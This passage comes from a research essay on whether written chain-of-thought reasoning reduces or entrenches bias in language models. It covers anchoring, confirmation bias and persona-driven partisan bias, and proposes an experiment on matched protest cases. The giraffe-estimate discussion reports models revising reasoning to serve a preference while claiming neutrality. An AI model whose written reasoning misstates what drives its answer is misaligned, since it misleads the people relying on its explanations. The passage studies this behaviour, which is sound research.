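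Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the amount of reasoning themselves, although a model may not use all the reasoning it is allowed. Betley and colleagues found that Claude models were less biased at higher reasoning settings. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) covers several non-political biases and reports that bias did not reliably fall as models reasoned more. Anchoring, the tendency of answers to shift toward a number that happens to appear in the question, was as strong with the most reasoning as with none. A small change to the prompt reduced anchoring on every item.

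Reasoning can also entrench a model's first guess. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) measured a model's initial belief by the probabilities it gave each answer without reasoning. That belief skewed both the reasoning the model wrote and how it used that reasoning to reach an answer. In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), a model first wrote "maybe in 2005" and later described itself as fairly sure of the date, without finding any new evidence. These results resemble the human experiments on climate arguments, where thinking strengthened the influence of prior beliefs rather than of party.

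### A direct test

No published experiment seems to have varied written reasoning on matched political cases and measured how the partisan gap in models' moral labels changes. Researchers could easily run one by having the same model rate matched protests with a left-wing persona, a right-wing persona and no persona, keeping every other setting fixed. They could interrupt each chain of thought at several fixed lengths and require a rating, so that the model could not stop reasoning early when its answer matched its political leaning.

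Leibo's theory predicts that the persona's bias will grow with the length of the chain of reasoning. If the bias didn't grow, the theory would be wrong about these cases, at least for models. Researchers could also start some chains with the persona's political loyalties and others with a neutral description of what the protesters did. If the first step influences the rest, the neutral opening should reduce the bias. Adding tables about gun bans and skin creams would show whether the model skips the calculation or does it and then rejects the result.

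### From models to human annotators

Experiments with language models can show that a proposed mechanism is possible. The giraffe estimates show that repeated revision can serve a preference even when the written reasoning includes claims of neutrality. They are also a reason to interpret human response times carefully, since an annotator may spend longer on a case because she dislikes her first answer.

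Language models can't show how often people reason this way. Kahan's explanation depends on what a person loses by disagreeing with her friends and coworkers, and a model has no friends or coworkers. A model given a persona may also reproduce a stereotype of a group rather than the way its members judge. Yang and colleagues compared personas defined by age, gender and ethnicity with real annotators from matching groups, using sentiment and common-sense questions. They found that the personas did not reliably bring the models' answers closer to the annotators' answers.

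A developer also cannot replace the 780 people in the pilot with 780 runs of one model. More runs would estimate that model's bias under that prompt more precisely, but they would not show how human annotators differ from one another.
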